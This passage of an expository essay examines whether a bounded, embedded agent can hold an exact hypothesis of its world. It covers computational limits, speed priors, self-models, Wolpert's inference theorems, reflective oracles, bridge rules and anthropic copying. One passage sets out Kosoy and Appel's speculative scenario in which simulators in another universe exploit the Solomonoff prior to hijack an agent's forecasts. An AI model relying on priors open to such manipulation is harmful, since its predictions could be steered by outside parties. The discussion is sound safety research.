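Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) make a stronger assumption, that a fast algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest quick program for any string. This would rule out one-way functions and so break modern cryptography. Under this assumption, they construct a single forecaster that works for every world whose program has s bits and runs in t steps. Its probabilities are nearly right at almost every position. The number of observations it needs grows in proportion to s, and its running time grows as a power of t. The forecaster is therefore practical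 only if the universe is both simple and quick to compute. If the universe's program runs for 10^120 steps, the forecaster's running time is a power of 10^120, which is too long for anyone inside the universe to use it.

They also describe an efficient algorithm and prove, without unproven assumptions, that it predicts binary sequences accurately whenever any efficient algorithm can. This counts against the commenter's argument, because one could justify a bounded version of Solomonoff induction by how well it predicts compared with other efficient algorithms, without believing that the universe is simple and easy to compute.

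This guarantee, however, applies only if some efficient algorithm gets nearly the right probabilities at almost every position. If every second bit came from a pseudorandom source with a hidden seed, no efficient algorithm would meet that standard, so the guarantee would not cover even the other bits, however regular they were. Kosoy's theory starts from worlds like this, where only some properties are predictable.

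### Learning a law without running it

The argument so far assumes that an agent gets nothing from a hypothesis it cannot run. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* challenged this with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. One of two functions assigns a whole number to each graph, and the learner has to find out which.

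Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions of a graph is the right one. The first gives the size of the graph's largest clique, a group of points that are all joined to each other. The second gives the size of the largest group in which no two points are joined. Every known method of computing either number can take time that grows exponentially with the number of points. But the learner can ask for the function's value on a triangle. The first function gives three and the second gives one, so a single question identifies the right function. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of computing individual hypotheses cannot be what makes learning hard, and that the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses must matter instead.

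An agent that can choose its experiments might identify the true laws from cases that take little computation. This is the best objection to the argument that the world is too hard to compute, and it describes how physics works. Physicists cannot calculate from first principles what a cat will do next, but they can calculate the colours of light that hydrogen emits, and measurements of hydrogen helped to establish quantum mechanics. An agent that learned this way would not need to give its hypotheses credit for predictions it had never worked out.

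But a learner that has identified the clique function still cannot predict the number for a large graph. If most of the graphs it sees are large, its forecasts will stay poor. In the first toy world, the agent starts with the right law and gains nothing from it. The clique example therefore shows that a bounded agent can learn which law is true, but it does not restore the guarantee that the agent's forecasts will become accurate.

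*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the objection. It studies a learner that must label each item in a series 0 or 1. For example, the items might be numbers from a pseudorandom source, with the label 1 for any number above a fixed threshold. The learner can't predict the next number, but it can learn the threshold and label each number as it arrives. The paper gives a single algorithm that learns to label items from any source that a fast program can simulate, even if the source itself is unlearnable. So an agent that only needs answers to certain questions may not need to forecast everything it sees.

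Their result assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known class, so the rule has to be realizable but the whole world does not. They show that if the labels may follow any rule, learning can fail even with a perfect simulator of the source. The learner then needs a simulator that can continue from the data already seen. If one-way functions exist, continuing this way is infeasible for the universal simulator that covers every fast source.

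The difficulty of search also affects the bound on mistakes. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest fast program for the source. The efficient algorithm's bound contains a term of about K² × 2^K, multiplied by a measure of how rich the class of rules is. For a 500-bit program, K² × 2^K is about 2^518, more than the number of observations any agent could make. Another version of the algorithm has a bound proportional to K, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of observations. The efficient version's running time depends on the source's, so the source must also be fast to compute.

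### What the reply to the clique example establishes

The commenter who replied in that discussion accepted that the complexity of the whole class is what matters, but called the point "mostly immaterial" because, outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. The commenter then listed three properties one would want in a hypothesis class: people can specify it in practice, a learner can learn it in a feasible time, and it contains an exact description of the real universe. The commenter found it "extremely implausible" that any class has all three, and concluded that non-realizability is unavoidable.

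Classes with two of the properties are easy to find. The class of all programs can be written down, and it contains the universe if the universe is computable, but nobody can feasibly learn it. A class that contains only the true laws leaves nothing to learn, but specifying it requires already knowing the laws. A class of small, fast models is easy to specify and often easy to learn, but it probably leaves out the exact truth.

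The commenter argues for part of this. People build learning algorithms because they do not know most of what the algorithm will need, and writing down even what they do know would take too much work. A practical hypothesis class therefore has to be very broad and can contain little specific information. The results on one-way functions suggest that broad classes are hard to learn, even when every hypothesis in them is fast to compute.

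The commenter asserts the rest without proving that a class cannot have all three properties. People already know a great deal about physical laws, so a designer might come close by giving the agent a class made up of today's theories and some possible extensions. This class might be narrow enough to search, and easy experiments might be enough to choose between its members. Whether it contained the exact truth would depend on how close physicists are to a final theory.

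How convincing the reply is depends on what "learn" means. If it means identifying the true laws, the claim is plausible but unproved. If it means coming to forecast as well as the true laws would allow, the agent is already blocked by the amount of computation needed to run the laws, and the breadth of the class hardly matters. The second meaning is the one that matters for the theorems that make realizability valuable.

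### Priors that penalize slow programs

A defender of realizability could respond by building computation time into the prior. Solomonoff suggested something like this in 1964, as Hirahara and Nanashima note. One considers the shortest program that prints a string within a fixed number of steps, rather than the shortest program regardless of running time. A computer can in principle calculate the forecasts of such a prior, because it can stop every program at the limit. But a program that needs more steps than the limit gets no weight, so if the true laws take that long to compute, the prior is misspecified in the way Kosoy describes.

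Schmidhuber's speed prior avoids this because dividing by the running time leaves even slow programs with some weight. An algorithm can still compute its forecasts to any desired accuracy, because the slowest programs contribute too little to matter. One commenter thought that most results about Solomonoff induction would still hold with a reasonable penalty of this kind.

The size of the penalty on physics depends on the kind of computer. On a quantum computer that needed Lloyd's 10^120 operations, the penalty would be about 399 bits. A 500-bit program for the universe would then have roughly the same weight as a 900-bit program that ran instantly. The agent's loss bound would rise from 500 bits to about 900, which is still tiny.

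The usual definition of the prior, however, assumes an ordinary computer, and the best general methods for simulating quantum systems on one take time that grows exponentially with the system's size. For a system of 10^90 quantum bits, that could mean around 2^(10^90) steps and a penalty of about 10^90 bits. The agent could never collect enough evidence to overcome this penalty. It would prefer a theory in which quantum mechanics holds in small experiments and breaks down in larger ones, because that theory takes much less computation. If quantum mechanics is exactly true, the agent would be wrong about the basic laws, and it would expect large quantum computers to fail however well the small ones worked.

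Several people have objected to time penalties for this reason. One commenter would consider quantum mechanics a likely hypothesis even if simulating it took more than polynomial time. Another would judge physical theories by their length alone, because a thrown ball follows its path without anyone first having to derive it. Bennett likewise states Occam's razor as a preference for the most economical hypothesis, even if the path from it to the observations is "long and complicated".

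The objection is persuasive if the prior is meant to express what the agent should believe about the laws of nature, since nothing known about physics suggests that nature is limited to computations we can easily run. But an agent also needs forecasts, and it can make them only with programs it can run. A mild penalty leaves the true laws enough weight to be believed, but the agent cannot use them. A penalty severe enough to leave only usable programs removes the true laws, unless they happen to need little computation. In the second toy world no such penalty helps, because the true program is already fast and the agent cannot find it.

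## Whether an agent can hold an exact model of a world that contains it

The obstacles so far come from the agent's limited computing power. Another argument, based on size, would apply however fast the agent's hardware was. MIRI's remark that an agent cannot fit inside its own head rests on the idea that a complete self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, even though it is only one part of the agent. The self-model would also have to include a model of itself, and so on without end.

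An agent cannot hold an exact model of a world that contains it if the model uses a separate piece of memory for each piece of the world. An agent with 1,000 bits of memory can be in 2^1000 states, so it cannot have a different state for every state of a larger world. But a short program can describe a large world, including a world that contains the program.

### Self-reproducing programs

Some programs print their own complete source code without reading it from anywhere. The same trick works in English:

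Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The quoted phrase is copied twice, once without quotation marks as the instruction and once with them as the text the instruction works on, so the quotations don't nest endlessly.

An agent can describe its world in the same way. In a world of a billion cells, a few thousand could be the agent's memory. The agent could store a text there that describes everything except the memory's contents, leaves a gap for them, and ends with the instruction to fill the gap with the text itself. This gives the agent a complete description of its world, from which it can work out the state of any cell, including the cells that hold the text. The rest of the world can be any size, but its description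 must be short enough for the text to fit in the memory.

In an online discussion of embedded agents, a commenter raised self-reproducing programs as a counterexample to the size argument and added a second construction. Let A′ be a program for an agent, and let W(A′) be a program for a world that contains A′. A′ cannot contain W(A′) written out in full, because W(A′) contains A′ and is therefore longer. But a different program A, which does exactly what A′ does in every situation, can contain W(A′). For example, A′ might build W(A′) from a template whenever it needs it, while A stores the finished text.

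An agent that runs A then has an exact account of how its world behaves, with A′ in the agent's place. It does not have to know at first that A and A′ are equivalent, but it would need to discover this to see what its own choices cause. The commenter concluded that it makes little sense to call the agent "smaller" than the world, because programs of very different lengths can behave identically.

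The construction assumes that the agent affects the rest of the world only through its behaviour. On a real computer, A and A′ would take different amounts of time and give off different amounts of heat, so W(A′) would be slightly wrong about a world in which the agent runs A. The text with a gap does not have this problem, because it specifies what is in the agent's memory.

### Predicting one's own next act

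Suppose an agent has an exact description of its world at 11:00 and wants to know what it will do at noon. It simulates the world on a computer fast enough to run the simulation at half the speed of reality. At noon, the simulated clock shows 11:30. The simulated agent has spent half an hour running its own simulation, in which the clock shows 11:15, and each further nested simulation has covered half as much time as the one containing it. None of these simulations reaches noon in time for the agent to learn what it will do.

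A faster computer would not help the agent simulate its own world, because the simulation would have to reproduce that computer's work too. If the agent takes n steps to reach its decision, a step-by-step simulation of the world has to include those n steps and everything else that happens meanwhile, so it cannot finish in fewer than n steps.

The agent can still succeed if there is a shortcut, and ordinary planning provides one. The agent leaves its own decision open, works out roughly what would follow from each option, and picks the best. It then knows what it will do because it has decided, and it may know this long before it acts. An agent that has resolved to turn left whatever its simulation shows can also predict that it will turn left. But the results on fast-forwarding suggest that no shortcut works for every system.

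If an agent predicts whether it will press a button and then does the opposite, its prediction will always be false, and no shortcut can help. MIRI compares this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. A description of such an agent can still be short and perfectly accurate, and an observer who doesn't tell the agent the prediction could easily predict what it will do.

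### Limits on Laplace's demon

The physicist David Wolpert turned this paradox into a theorem about anything that acquires information, whether by observation, prediction, memory or control. His *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) starts from the set of all possible histories of a universe and defines an inference device as a pair of functions on that set. One function gives the device's setup, including the question it considers, and the other gives its yes-or-no answer. Both depend on the history because the device is part of the universe. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device answers "yes" exactly when the quantity has that value.

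No device can infer every quantity, because no device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup in which it answers "yes" exactly when its answer is "no", and no such setup exists. Wolpert calls this result the first demon theorem, after the all-knowing intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined could calculate the whole future from the present.

The proof assumes nothing about physics or computing power, so the theorem also holds in a finite, deterministic universe and for devices more powerful than any computer. Adding devices to cover the first one's failures does not help, because the whole collection counts as one larger device, and the theorem applies to that device too.

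The theorem guarantees only one quantity that a given device cannot infer, and a second device may be able to infer that quantity. Wolpert also rejects the stronger claim that a prediction about someone's future can never account for the effect of that person learning the prediction. Engineers routinely account for such effects in control theory. A commuter relies on the same effect when she predicts that she will leave at six and therefore sets an alarm for six.

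An agent inside its world can therefore hold an exact description of that world, but it cannot count on exact and timely answers to every question about it. This limit would remain even if the world's laws took almost no computation to run. It concerns guaranteed yes-or-no answers, whereas a Bayesian agent needs only the right probabilities.

### Other agents of equal power

An agent entirely outside its world can have the same difficulty if the world contains other agents as complex as itself. To predict another agent exactly, it might run that agent's program, but that program may be running the first agent's program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Vizzini in *The Princess Bride*, who tries to infer which of two cups is poisoned from what his opponent thinks he thinks.

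By Wolpert's second demon theorem, two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. For example, if Bob is asked whether Alice is answering "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob is answering "no", at least one of them must be wrong. If both were correct, Bob's "yes" would mean that Alice is answering "yes", and therefore that Bob is answering "no". Bob's "no" would mean that Alice is answering "no", and therefore that Bob is answering "yes". Both cases are contradictory.

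For Bayesian agents, the question is whether each can have a grain of truth about the others. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, observe that a Bayesian agent "usually needs to be more powerful than its environment". Two agents that are part of each other's environment cannot both meet this requirement.

They illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and will then defect in every later round. The best reply to these beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's hypothesis class contains the other's strategy. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's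 last move, it no longer contains the best reply.

Adding the missing strategy to the class does not solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this would change the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best reply, and the new best reply might also be missing from the class. The class has to contain the best replies to beliefs about its own strategies. Finding a large class with this property is known as the grain of truth problem.

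### Reflective oracles

The solution by Leike and colleagues uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than p. The program that the query is about may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. An oracle that meets these conditions for every program is called reflective.

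Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow a random answer at that probability, and a forecast of 50% is exactly right. Because the oracle's random answers make the program's behaviour random too, no program that relies on the oracle can reliably do the opposite of what its answers imply.

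Leike and colleagues take all programs with access to such an oracle as the hypothesis class. This class contains every computable world, as well as the Bayesian agents that act optimally under a wide range of priors over the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis, concludes that such an agent has a grain of truth even if its world contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. An agent can therefore, in principle, hold an exact hypothesis about other agents as powerful as itself.

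A grain of truth does not ensure good decisions, since an agent may never test its false beliefs about actions it avoids, especially where mistakes can be permanent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in the extreme, any fixed way of behaving can look optimal under beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply to the others tends to one.

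A bounded agent could not rely on any of this. No program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one, with answers that eventually become as accurate as one likes, but nobody can tell when they are accurate enough. The program searches through tables of provisional answers. At stage k, each table covers the first k questions to a precision of 2^−k, and the program looks for contradictions by running the machines in those questions for k steps. At stage 10, there are already more than 10^30 possible tables.

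Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, fill gaps in the 2016 work, which they say did not fully solve the problem as game theorists had originally posed it. They prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game, with beliefs drawn from this class, end up close to an equilibrium. They also doubt the theory's assumption that all players use the same oracle, because it is "hard to see" what would justify this for people. They suggest that the assumption may suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind. It is more natural for an agent that only predicts itself and its world to use one oracle for both tasks, and the theory does not require the world to use an oracle.

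### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, predicts its observations but not its own actions. Its policy is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so a world containing AIXI is outside its hypothesis class. An obvious repair is to treat actions and observations as a single sequence and predict it with the Solomonoff prior. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI and test it on a simple world where each observation repeats the agent's last action.

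For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct observations provably falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Its total log loss therefore grows without limit, even though the copying rule that generates the observations is simple. Ordinary AIXI has this rule among its hypotheses, so its loss stays bounded whatever actions it takes.

The failure is a worst case. No program can generate the harmful sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. They also show that the agent learns every deterministic world of the relevant kind if one rescales its forecasts at each step to sum to one. Without rescaling, the Solomonoff prior's forecasts do not sum to one. They consider a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle the better solution, because its own actions then come from a process within its hypothesis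 class, but they call its continued need for unlimited computation a "serious" limitation.

Meulemans and colleagues develop self-prediction much further. In their theory, a hypothesis is a whole universe that produces the agent's actions and observations in one stream. The agent forecasts both with a "reflective universal inductor", which is a weighted average of all programs of a certain kind. Each program can look up the average's own forecasts, so the definition is circular, and their central theorem is that a forecaster satisfying it exists. Its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every universe that one of these programs describes, including those where other agents use the same forecaster.

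An agent that regards its own actions as part of the world can treat its choice as evidence about what other agents will do. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, deciding to cooperate makes it more confident that the copy will cooperate too. It would have no reason to draw this inference if it regarded its actions as separate from the world.

The inductor has an advantage over a reflective oracle. When a program may run forever without producing output, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily, while the inductor leaves it unassigned, as Solomonoff's method does. In return, all the agents must share one prior, and each program can consult the inductor only a limited number of times per bit of output, so the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

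Even with these restrictions, a bounded agent cannot use the theory, because the programs may still compute for any length of time between consultations and the oracle behind the inductor need not be computable. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in AI systems built on models that learn to predict actions and observations together. Such a system can forecast its own behaviour, but the convergence theorem does not apply to it unless the system's hypotheses include the truth.

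### A finite agent in a larger world

The agents in these theories reason about themselves as parts of the world, but their computing power comes from outside it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) draws a similar distinction between two models. In the first, the world contains the agent's code and memory and can alter both, but a machine outside the world, with unlimited computing power, runs the code. In the second, the world itself runs the agent, so the agent has no more memory or computing power than the world can provide. The paper defines the best agent as the initial program, within a length limit, that leads to the best expected results. Programmers can use this definition to judge programs, but it does not give the agent a method for finding the truth about its world.

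In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues also study an agent that its world computes. Their example world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The agent is a finite machine made of cells, some for its inputs, some for its outputs and the rest for its internal state. They prove that the size of the internal state limits the agent's capacity, so there are always input-output patterns it cannot produce.

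This is a precise form of the size argument, and it still allows the agent to hold an exact description of its world. The rule of the Game of Life fits into one sentence: a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. An agent on the grid could store the rule, and the starting pattern too, if that was simple enough. Forecasting from the current state would be much harder. The state of a cell 100 steps from now can depend on any of the 40,401 cells in a surrounding square, and a machine built of cells needs many steps to calculate even one update.

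Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a finite agent should keep adapting instead of searching for a final model. They propose a goal called interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour much easier to predict. The exact value of interactivity depends on description lengths that no algorithm can compute in general, so they use prediction errors instead. They prove that an agent that stops learning scores lower on this measure than it could.

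A bounded agent can use this method, but the method does not guarantee that the agent's model will ever be exactly right. It has been tested on neural networks, with each agent observing only its own actions. Agents with linear networks sustained their interactivity, and larger networks did better. The agent with a more flexible, nonlinear network soon failed, and its actions showed no predictable structure.

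## What it takes to locate the agent in the world

An agent on the Game of Life grid could store the rule and the starting pattern and still be unable to predict its next input, because neither specifies which cells are the agent. The same problem arises in real physics, where a program for the laws and the initial state produces a history of quantum fields, but a hypothesis has to give probabilities for the agent's next observation, such as the brightness of each pixel in its camera. In Filan's interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy concludes that the laws of physics on their own "are not a valid hypothesis".

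A bridge rule specifies where the agent is in the physical world and how physical states become its observations. If the agent acts, the rule must also specify how its choices become physical events, such as currents in a robot's motors. The agent's hypothesis class therefore has to contain the laws together with the right bridge rule, and the 500 bits that Yudkowsky allowed cover only the laws.

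### The length of an address

The observable universe has a radius of about 46 billion light years and a volume of about 4 × 10^83 litres. Picking out one of those litres takes log₂(4 × 10^83), or about 278 bits. The universe is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so picking out one second of its history takes another 59 bits. Therefore 337 bits are enough to locate one litre during one second, and narrowing this to a cubic micrometre and a microsecond would add only 70 more.

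Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gets a shorter address by counting objects instead of volumes. If one sorts the stars that have ever existed, perhaps 3 × 10^22 of them, by date of birth, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits.

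The first count assumes that we already know roughly where we are, because it covers only the observable universe, the region whose light has had time to reach us. If the whole universe is much larger, as many cosmologists think, each thousandfold increase in volume adds ten bits. Hutter's count assumes a program that can recognise stars, planets and people in the raw output of the laws, but the 111 bits do not include the length of that program.

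If the laws describe every quantum branch, as in Tegmark's argument, the agent's address must also specify a branch, so it gets longer with every chance event. The extra bits equal the loss from treating those events as random, so they put the agent at no disadvantage.

The largest unknown is the decoder, the part of the bridge rule that turns physical states into sensor readings. It has to find the camera's sensor among the quantum fields, read the charge in each pixel and put the pixels in the right order. It also has to follow the camera as the Earth carries it around the Sun. At 30 kilometres a second, the camera would leave a one-litre region fixed relative to the Sun within a few millionths of a second. Nobody has written such a decoder or knows how long the shortest one would be.

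In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws, but they give no count. Hutter guesses that a program for the Standard Model and gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. An address of 337 bits is small by comparison, so if Hutter is roughly right, Kosoy and Appel's claim depends almost entirely on the decoder's length. If the laws took only 500 bits, even a very compact decoder would probably be longer than they are.

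### Why the extra length might not matter

A defender of realizability can accept all of this, because the loss bound still applies. The bridge rule makes the true hypothesis longer, but each extra bit of length adds at most one bit to the agent's total loss. If the laws take 16,000 bits, the address 337 and the decoder 100,000, the agent would lose at most about 116,000 bits, roughly the size of a small photograph, over its whole future by not knowing them at the start.

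Kosoy and Appel state this defence before answering it. A learner that uses Solomonoff's method "only needs to make a kilobyte worth of predictive mistakes" to match any predictor about a kilobyte long. The defence is correct as a claim about total log loss with unlimited computing power. Their objections concern learners that have to act, learners that can actually be run, and the reasons for preferring short hypotheses.

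### What a long bridge rule costs a learner

For practical algorithms, learning time can grow faster than the length of the hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel cite a bound on regret that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved for Thompson sampling in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Kosoy and Appel say that, under this bound, the time needed to reach a given level of regret grows with the square of the entropy, the agent's initial uncertainty in bits. A bridge rule that tripled this uncertainty would then make learning take nine times as long. The agent also has more hypotheses to test and has to test each more often.

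The gap can be much wider when the agent must find the right action. In another of their examples, an agent gets a reward only if it enters the correct n-digit password. A 20-digit password takes only 66 bits to describe, but trying all 10^20 possibilities at one per second would take about three trillion years. During that time, the agent could forecast almost perfectly and keep its log loss within the bound by predicting that every attempt will fail, but it would earn no reward.

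The password game is an extreme case in which a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about the right answer. A camera gives the agent more information because every frame is evidence about where the camera is. The agent could quickly rule out most wrong addresses if it could work out what it would see from each one. The password game is a closer comparison for the part of the bridge rule that connects choices to physical events, since an agent may have to try an action to learn what it does.

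Another objection is that the need for a bridge rule weakens the case for a simplicity prior. People trust short hypotheses because the laws of nature seem to be simple, but the agent's hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, and a program for that stream is not especially short once it includes a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel add that such an agent initially considers itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally hard to specify. It then has to use data to rule out possibilities that a sensible reasoner would never have taken seriously.

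### A towel over the camera

The same prior gives too much weight to some strange laws. Suppose someone is about to throw a towel over the agent's camera for the first time. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics will continue. Another is that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and then the strength of electromagnetism changes.

For an agent whose hypotheses describe its own observations, "every pixel is black" is a very short condition. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write down, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first, and nothing the agent has seen counts against it. Many such exceptions are possible, and their weights add up. For a physicist, the exception is extremely complicated, because a law that referred to one particular camera would first have to define that camera in terms of particles and fields. In the interview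 with Filan, Kosoy calls the second hypothesis "completely crazy" from the perspective of scientific reasoning.

This objection does not contradict the loss bound either. Covering the camera once would refute most of these exceptions, and the agent would lose few bits. The objection is more serious for an agent that must decide beforehand whether to let someone cover the camera, particularly if it cannot undo its decision.

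### Theories that include the observer

Hutter's proposal makes the bridge rule an explicit part of a physical theory. A complete theory consists of two programs. The first, q, generates the whole universe as a string of bits. The second, s, reads that string and extracts what one observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observer's past observations exactly, one should choose the pair with the smallest total:

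length of q + length of s.

Without the second term, worthless theories would win. For example, a tiny program can write out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in a single line. That line contains every finite string of bits, including an exact digital recording of our universe if such a recording is finite. But stating the recording's position takes as many bits as the recording itself, so s would be enormous. A program that runs every possible program also contains our universe if our universe is computable. Locating our universe there requires specifying the program that generates it, so the theory ends up slightly longer than ordinary physics.

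Hutter's rule also explains why it can be worth moving the observer out of the centre. A Sun-centred model makes the planets' orbits simpler, which shortens q, but it lengthens s, which now has to convert those orbits into positions in the Earth's sky. If it fits the data as well as an Earth-centred model does, it is better only if it shortens q by more than it lengthens s.

For theories that involve chance, Hutter adds the log loss on the observations so far, so the total is the quantity in Solomonoff's loss bound. The proposal therefore accounts for the bridge rule without making it shorter, and it ignores running time. Hutter grants that a theory's tractability affects how useful it is, but sets this aside when judging whether it is a theory of everything.

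UDASSA, short for "universal distribution and absolute self-selection assumption", applies the Solomonoff prior to the question of who one is. Wei Dai came up with it in the late 1990s and later rejected it. On the usual reading, a program generates a world and then extracts one observer's experiences from it, and one is more likely to be an observer whom a short program can pick out.

This method leads to odd results. Imagine 1,000 people with identical experiences in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000, and suppose that the shortest way to pick one out is to write the room number in binary. Room 1 takes one bit and room 1,000 takes ten, so each occupant should think room 1 is 512 times as likely as room 1,000. Nothing about the people justifies this difference, and a different universal computer could make different rooms more likely. The method can, however, handle infinitely many rooms, because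 probabilities that shrink with the length of a room's description can sum to one, while equal probabilities cannot. The method also relies on a guess that the shortest programs neatly separate the world from the observer, which they might not do.

Müller (2026) goes further in *Algorithmic Idealism* and denies that an agent has a fundamental location. An agent at a given moment is a "self state", an abstract pattern such as the information in a brain, and what can happen to it next depends only on this pattern. If a universe contains many exact copies of the pattern, there is no fact about which copy the agent is. The chance of each possible next state is the probability that a universal method of induction would assign it.

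In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a string of bits that grows one bit at a time, and Solomonoff's method gives the probability of each new bit. Müller's earlier paper, *Law without law* (2017), proves that for any computable random process of description length K, the agent's observations will come to follow that process with probability at least 2^−K, as if the agent were part of a world with those laws. Simple worlds are therefore the most likely to appear.

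In a footnote, however, Müller points out that the length K covers the agent's place in the world as well as the world itself. If the theory is true, Solomonoff's forecasts are correct by definition, and no program for an external world needs to be exactly right. But no algorithm can compute those forecasts, and Müller says the theory will never be a good practical replacement for physics. The bit model also assumes that self states never lose information, which is unrealistic for people, and Müller is still working on a version without this assumption.

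### A cheap prior for bridge rules

If the true hypothesis needs a long bridge rule, false hypotheses that need only a short one also gain an advantage. Kosoy and Appel imagine intelligent beings in another universe who want to influence ours. These beings simulate an agent's surroundings and record the results in a place that is easy to specify in terms of their own physics, so the hypothesis that the agent is in the simulation needs only a short bridge rule. In the interview, Kosoy suggests that this might save 100 bits, which would make the simulation hypothesis about 10^30 times as likely as the true one. The simulators could then make the agent's forecasts go wrong when they choose.

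This scenario is speculative. It works only if the other universe, together with whatever leads its inhabitants to choose this agent, takes fewer bits to specify than the true laws and bridge rule. The Solomonoff prior does not rule that out.

In an online discussion of the problem, a commenter proposed using different priors for the two parts of a hypothesis. The physics comes from the Solomonoff prior. The bridge rule is a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as it reads its input. One draws the number of states from a distribution with a very high average, fills in the machine's table of moves at random, and runs the machine on the output of the physics program. Such a machine takes little computation to run, even if its table is very long. Because the prior already allows for long bridge rules, a hypothesis gains little by having a short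 one.

Another commenter objected that the physics could be a giant universe that runs every program, leaving the automaton to select the right one without using extra bits. The first replied that this selection would take many bits, estimating that a random automaton with m states has roughly an m^−n chance of selecting a given n-bit program. With a million states, selecting a 500-bit program would take about 10,000 bits, so it would be far better to put the program in the physics, which would take 500.

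The reply seems right as far as it goes, but the proposer hoped for a theorem and did not have one. The critic still worried that the simulators could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. The proposal also does not reduce the computation needed for physics. The automaton takes little compute to run, but it cannot start reading until the physics program has produced some output.

### When the agent can be copied

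Bridge rules assume that the agent has one location at a time. This is false in anthropic reinforcement learning, a setting described by Kosoy in which the usual kind of hypothesis fails even though the physics is simple. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a transition kernel gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. In Kosoy's version, the kernel outputs a list of next states, because the world can copy the agent.

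Suppose a blue robot always turns into one red robot, and a red robot always turns into one blue robot and one red robot. Each robot remembers its past colours. Starting with one blue robot, there is one red robot after the first step and one of each colour after the second. After the third step there are three robots, then five, then eight.

The fraction of robots that remember having been blue at step 2 changes from step to step. It is one in two at step 2, one in three at step 3, two in five at step 4, and three in eight at step 5. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis about a single robot's history gives a single probability to "blue at step 2", so it cannot match the memories of a typical robot at every step, even though the rule for the robots is exact and contains no randomness.

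In this example the problem fades with time, because the proportion settles at about 38% and a hypothesis with suitable probabilities would work well for later robots. But the problem may persist if the robots can choose their actions. Suppose each robot tosses a fair coin and presses one of two buttons. The first button copies every robot that saw heads, and the second copies every robot that saw tails. If six robots toss three heads and three tails and all press the first button, six robots will remember heads and three will remember tails. If they all press the second, the numbers are reversed. A typical robot will remember heads two-thirds of the time if the robots always press the first button, and one-third of the time if they always press the second.

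The probability of heads therefore seems to depend on which button the robot presses afterwards. An ordinary hypothesis can make the probability of an observation depend on earlier actions but not on later ones, so no ordinary hypothesis fits both policies. Kosoy proposes using an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, which allows a set of probability distributions instead of just one. Kosoy expects an agent with this hypothesis to do about as well as possible, but had not checked this in general.

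The failure depends on what counts as a good forecast. If we score each toss once, 50% is right, and "the coin is fair and the buttons copy robots" describes the physical process exactly. The example shows that an agent can have such a description available even though no ordinary hypothesis about its own experiences is correct.

### Letting the agent look for itself

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism locates the agent without bridge rules. Each hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, and the agent works out where it is by looking for its own program. The agent can know this program for the same reason a program can print its own source code.

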